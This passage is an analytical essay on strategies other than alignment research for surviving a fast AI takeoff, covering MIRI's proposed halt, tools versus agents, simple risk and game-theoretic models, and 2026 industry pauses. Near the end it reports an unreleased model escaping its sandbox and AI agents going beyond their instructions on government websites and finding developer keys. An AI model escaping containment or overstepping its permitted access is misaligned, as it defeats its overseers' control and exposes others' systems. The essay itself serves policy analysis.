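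A group might instead gain a decisive advantage with narrow AI, which is very good at particular tasks but can't improve itself. The post *narrow ai nanny reaching strategic advantage via narrow ai* outlines how this could happen and suggests that it's most likely to happen in an intelligence agency of a nuclear superpower. It calls the solution "dangerous but realistic". The agency wouldn't have to align a general AI, but everyone else would have to trust the agency with power over the whole world. It would also have to gain that power before anyone built general AI, without provoking other nuclear powers.

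In *What could we do about intelligence explosion?*, Dewey (2014) thought that people probably didn't know enough to plan and carry out a complete solution. He suggested helping whoever would eventually face the problem to be well informed about the risks, able to coordinate, and equipped with the necessary technical knowledge. Only the last of these is alignment research. He compared this approach to climate science, where researchers did valuable work long before anyone proposed a solution and simple models have remained useful. But he noted that this process may take tens to hundreds of years, which is a problem for anyone who expects general AI within ten.

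### MIRI's case for a halt

MIRI did more than anyone to spread the argument for doing alignment work first, but it now recommends an effective worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, with tight control over what people need to build it. In *The Problem*, its research leaders put the chance of human extinction at more than 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

MIRI doesn't think a well-funded crash programme of alignment research would save us, because too few experts can recognise a proposal that would work, and everyone with a favourite proposal has an incentive to exaggerate its merits. Whoever ran the programme would have to be willing to reject every proposal at first. MIRI thinks alignment could easily take several generations of researchers, and that we are extremely unlikely to have that long unless people stop building more powerful AI systems.

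As a first step, MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch" for the most advanced AI development. Governments would identify the developers, track the necessary hardware and confine the work to a limited number of monitored sites. They would also agree in advance on who could order a shutdown and how it would happen. MIRI hopes people who oppose a ban would still support an off switch, because it would also be useful in smaller emergencies, such as AI systems flooding the internet with traffic.

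*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which Barnett and Scher (2025) wrote for MIRI, sets out the plan in more detail and compares it with three alternatives. In the first, the United States runs a national project to race for superintelligence and tries to control AI development everywhere. In the second, AI is left mostly to private companies, as it is now. In the third, countries slow one another down by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. Barnett and Scher rate the dangers of each as follows.

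| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Lock-in" means the world gets stuck with something bad, such as a permanent global dictatorship. Barnett and Scher call a halt "the most credible path to avoiding human extinction". MIRI has moved its effort towards policy and public communication since mid-2023.

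MIRI therefore accepts the argument's premises about danger but not its conclusion. It has become so pessimistic about finishing the research in time that it considers a worldwide ban more achievable, even though it hasn't become optimistic about governments. MIRI hasn't rejected alignment research, which Barnett and Scher think could take decades during a halt. But anyone who says that a fast takeoff leaves no choice except alignment research has to explain why MIRI is wrong about a ban.

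The table's ratings are the judgements of Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt. Each rating applies once a scenario has come about and doesn't account for the difficulty of bringing it about. Barnett and Scher themselves describe a halt as difficult to implement and incomplete as a strategy, but that doesn't necessarily make it a poor choice. Suppose a campaign has a 10% chance of achieving a halt, and a good outcome is 80% likely if it succeeds. If it fails, a fast takeoff follows, in which the chance of a good outcome, F, is 2%. The campaign then raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 2% to 9.8%. Alignment research would have to multiply F by almost five to do as well.

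A halt also has to last. A ban with a 2% chance of collapsing each year has a 36% chance of surviving for fifty years. With an annual chance of 0.5%, this rises to 78%. The temptation to break the ban could also grow as better hardware and more efficient methods put the forbidden systems within reach of more people.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) is pessimistic about getting countries to agree at all. It argues that past successes in arms control aren't enough of a precedent, because each country would be giving up a possible military advantage while suspecting that its rivals were secretly pursuing it. A single global project would remove the competition, but it would give whoever ran it enormous power, which might be worse than the competition. Barnett and Scher's "medium" rating for lock-in seems to reflect a similar worry.

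Threats of sabotage require less trust than a treaty, since each country acts in its own interest. However, security at the main projects would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the AI but weak enough for rival governments to monitor the projects and interfere. Today's large data centres are fairly easy to find and damage. If someone discovered how to train a dangerous system on much less hardware, as Byrnes expects, threats of sabotage and the off switch would both become less effective.

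Some people who reject the premise that alignment research is the only viable path don't favour a halt either. In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Vinding complains that people concerned about AI sometimes move too quickly from believing that AI will dominate the future to concluding that technical research on fast takeoff is the best response. In *Thoughts on AI pause*, he also doubts that pushing for a pause is the best way to reduce the worst risks. These positions are consistent, because the existence of alternatives to alignment research doesn't establish which option is best.

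### Tools instead of agents

People might also build a less dangerous kind of general AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticises the institute for overlooking the difference between a tool and an agent. An agent works out which action would best achieve some aim and then takes it. A tool does the same calculation but shows the result to a person, who decides what to do.

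Karnofsky's example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no reason to trick anyone into taking it. Karnofsky thought a general AI could work the same way, and that such a tool might help so much with alignment that any earlier theory of friendly AI would become irrelevant.

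Some people thought an AI able to improve itself would have to be an agent. He replied that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and then stop, leaving people with a better tool. Others thought a tool would need to act in the world to collect data. He replied that it could work with the data it had and recommend what people should collect next.

The last objection was that somebody would build an agent anyway to get ahead of competitors. Karnofsky accepted that this might happen but thought it counted against the institute. A programmer reckless enough to release a powerful agent to gain an advantage wouldn't slow the project down to apply a theory of friendly AI. The right response would be security measures to stop such people. This is a strong point, and it applies to any alignment method that requires extra time or money.

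Since then, companies have deliberately built agents. Customers want AI that completes a task, and waiting for a person to approve every step slows it down. Karnofsky expected calculation and action to be easy to separate, but if they are, they are also easy to recombine. Someone with a tool that recommends the next computer command can write a short program that carries out every recommendation.

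A few agents could undo much of the benefit of using tools. If forty-five projects use tools with a 0.5% risk of catastrophe each, and five use agents with a 5% risk each, the chance of surviving all fifty is 62%. The five agent projects contribute slightly more of the danger than the forty-five tool projects.

Tools can also be dangerous if people can't judge their advice. A driver can tell whether a route goes through a lake, but perhaps nobody could tell whether a thousand-page plan for a new AI contains a fatal mistake. Tools are still useful where people can check the answers. Using more of them would probably reduce r, but it wouldn't end the period of risk unless people used them to carry out one of Dewey's four strategies.

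### A project to build safe AI can add to the danger

Karnofsky's more basic objection to the institute's plan was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the results. He put the chance of a disaster above 90% if the institute's researchers switched on an AI they had designed to be friendly and proved safe, even if a hundred of the most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof. The proof might contain an error, its definition of safety might be wrong, or the AI might have a flawed picture of the world that nobody noticed until the AI had made major changes to it.

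A project that tries to build a safe general AI is therefore another dangerous project. Whether it is worth the risk depends on what would happen without it. Suppose it has a chance s of succeeding and ending the period of risk, and a chance d of causing a catastrophe. If it does neither, the world has the same chance of survival, B, as it would have had without the project. The chance of survival with the project is

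s + (1 − s − d) × B

This is greater than B if

s / d > B / (1 − B)

If B is 50%, the project is worthwhile only if it is more likely to succeed than to cause a catastrophe. If B is 90%, success has to be nine times as likely as catastrophe. But if B is only 7.7%, as with Dewey's fifty projects, the project is worthwhile even if it is eleven times as likely to cause a catastrophe as to succeed.

The calculation shows why the exclusivity premise can be dangerous if it is wrong. Someone who thinks humanity is otherwise almost certainly doomed can justify an extremely risky attempt to build safe AI, and every company can reason this way about its competitors. But if people could achieve a halt that raised B to 50%, the same attempt would be reckless.

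One defence of such projects is that one more makes little difference when there are already many. With r at 5%, adding a project to five others lowers the chance of survival by 3.9 percentage points, while adding one to fifty lowers it by only 0.4. This is correct for each newcomer, but if fifty projects are all started for this reason, the chance of survival still falls to 7.7%. A better defence is that a safety-minded project may discover something that makes the others safer. Researchers who publish safety methods but don't build a general AI can provide the same benefit without adding another dangerous project, unless their methods also help others build powerful AI sooner.

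### Defences against dangerous technology

Some critics think alignment research concentrates on the wrong danger. They worry less about AI escaping human control than about the power it will give people. An AI with enough knowledge of biology to cure diseases would also have enough to cause them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose leaders wanted to bring about the apocalypse, made and used chemical weapons in the 1990s. A similar group could do far more harm with the help of an AI that had superhuman scientific ability.

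Aligning one AI wouldn't prevent this if other people could build or modify their own. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that retraining an open model to give much more help with dangerous viruses cost only a few hundred dollars. Alignment research could even make the problem worse, because it turns unreliable systems into attractive products, which bring in money to build more powerful ones. These critics would put more effort into laws, institutions and protective technology, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

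The critics' argument is a good reason to doubt that alignment is sufficient, but it is a weaker case for an alternative to alignment if takeoff is fast. Defenders of alignment research reply that imperfect defences only buy time, whereas an aligned superintelligence could protect people permanently. For example, developers might give it the principle of never creating a technology that human institutions can't manage. The critics can answer that somebody would still have to stop everyone else from building an AI without that principle, and that an AI powerful enough to do that might have to overrule the institutions it was supposed to respect.

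Barnett and Scher are also pessimistic about relying on defensive technology, because some weapons, particularly biological ones, seem much easier to make than to defend against. In the decay model, defences that halved the risk from each of fifty projects would raise the chance of survival from 7.7% to 28%, and the time gained could be enough to negotiate a ban or finish some alignment research. But defences designed for human attackers may do little against a hostile superintelligence, so they probably raise F less than they raise S, the chance of a good outcome in a slow takeoff.

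### When others choose too

A company or government deciding whether to start recursive self-improvement must consider what its competitors will do. At the event where his group compiled its spreadsheet of conditions, Conitzer heard people compare the situation to a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly but both would do better if neither did. Other participants thought the comparison was wrong. He tested it by modelling the choice as a two-player game.

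A player who starts self-improvement gains 1, but each self-improvement process also does expected damage r to *both* players. An r of 3/2 could mean a 5% chance of a disaster thirty times as bad as the benefit is good. If both players start and the risks add up, each receives 1 − 2r. The table gives the results for the three values of r that Conitzer considers.

| r | Both start | Only you start | Only the other starts | Neither starts |
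|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| 3/4 | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 |
| 3/2 | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |

Starting changes a player's own result by 1 − r, whatever the other player does. If r is 3/4, each player is better off starting, but if both start, each ends up with −1/2 instead of the 0 they would get if neither did. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and it occurs for any r between 1/2 and 1. If r is below 1/2, both players gain by going ahead. If r is above 1, as in the bottom row, starting is a mistake even for a player who doesn't care about the other.

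People who think the danger is very great therefore can't use the Prisoner's Dilemma to explain why a rational company would go ahead in this version of the game. A rational company that goes ahead must think the danger is smaller, or that its own work adds little to the existing danger.

Conitzer models the last possibility by supposing that self-improvement either always ends in disaster, whoever starts it, or never does. A second process then adds no risk, so if both players start, each receives 1 − r instead of 1 − 2r. For r = 3/2, the results are as follows.

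| | The other starts | The other doesn't start |
|---|---|---|
| **You start** | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| **You don't start** | −3/2 | 0 |

Each player's best choice now depends on what the other does. If the other starts, the danger exists either way, so it is better to start too and get the benefit. If the other doesn't start, it is better not to start. The game therefore has two equilibria, both starting and neither starting, in which neither player gains by changing course alone. Both players prefer the one in which neither starts.

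Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who both like candles and share a house that may be so flammable that one candle would burn it down. Someone living there alone would never light one, but someone whose neighbour lights candles every evening gains nothing by sitting in the dark. He thinks people could get into this situation through habit. The neighbours had always lit tiny candles safely, and carried on when only large ones were available. AI companies are similarly used to releasing the next system whenever they can.

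In this game, a player should start if the probability that the other will start is greater than

1 − 1/r

For r = 3/2, the threshold is one in three. A company could know that self-improvement was a terrible idea and still go ahead because it thought there was a 40% chance that its rival would. For r = 10, it would need to be more than 90% sure. Convincing companies that the danger is great therefore raises the threshold, and reliable ways of checking what competitors are doing could keep each company's estimate of the chance that a rival will go ahead below it. Inspections and monitored hardware would thus help even if they couldn't enforce a ban.

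Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere between the two versions. At r = 3/2, if a second process added half as much expected damage as the first, a player whose rival had started would still do better to start too, and there would still be two equilibria. If it added more than two-thirds as much, not starting would be better whatever the rival did.

In the version where risks add up, partial success in alignment research can do harm by making a dangerous technology just safe enough to be tempting. Suppose that research halves r from 3/2 to 3/4. Each process is now safer, but two sensible players who would previously have held back both start, and each player's payoff falls from 0 to −1/2. If further research brought r down to 1/4, both would be better off than if nobody had started. Real companies may not be so sensible, and for those that would have started at r = 3/2 anyway, any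 reduction in r is good. But the value of alignment research can still depend on whether people also coordinate.

### Have companies managed to slow down?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed training, so people can no longer dismiss a slowdown on the grounds that no leading company would agree to one. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, August 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training and shifted resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

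In September OpenAI paused again. The Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad reported in *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* that OpenAI's AI agents had gone beyond their instructions on American government websites. In one case they found developer keys to data at the Department of Education, although they collected only public information. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and expected to need more pauses as the technology developed. By then the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slower pace.

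Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed his September essay on the subject with a second on 30 November. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he announced that the company would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it wanted the model to meet a higher standard of safety. He said that no safety incident had caused the delay, and that the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. It had already moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to work such as safety and monitoring, and was moving more than a hundred other employees.

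The delay shows that a leading company can hold back before anything has gone wrong, even within two weeks of selling its shares to the public. It may also have cost less than one would expect. *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing infrastructure in the first half of 2026, only 27% of it on serving paying users. Most of the rest paid for training, research and free use, so a slower pace could make the company more profitable. This would make a pause easier to agree to than in Conitzer's games, where holding back means giving up a benefit. But the savings would last only as long as customers didn't leave for a competitor with a better model.

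These pauses are still far from the halt MIRI wants, which could last decades. Anthropic has also continued its smaller-scale research, and Amodei acknowledged that this would make up for part of the delay. Small experiments can lead to better algorithms, so a company could postpone a large training run and still make progress towards recursive self-improvement.

Pausing would also set a company back further just when pausing mattered most. If software efficiency triples each year, a company that stops for six weeks falls behind a competitor by a factor of only about 1.14. If progress were ten times as fast, the factor would be about 3.6. A company's willingness to pause now is therefore weak evidence that it would pause during a fast takeoff, unless companies had already agreed on rules that applied to everyone.

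Amodei accepts that voluntary measures aren't enough and has called for a US federal law. He wants companies to assess the risks before every new training run and before using a model internally, as well as before releasing it. They would have to report serious incidents publicly and give independent experts the same access as employees. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of any that were too dangerous. A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much more intelligent than people a superintelligence could become. Such a limit would act directly on takeoff, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommended, but only if someone could measure intelligence well enough to enforce it.

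Even if Congress passed everything Amodei asks for, the law wouldn't bind developers in other countries. MIRI says that rules in the United States and a few allied countries would not be enough. In the decay model, this is because the projects that carried on would keep adding risk. A company that wants a slowdown can reduce its own contribution to the risk and make it easier for others to follow, but only governments can force the rest to slow down.
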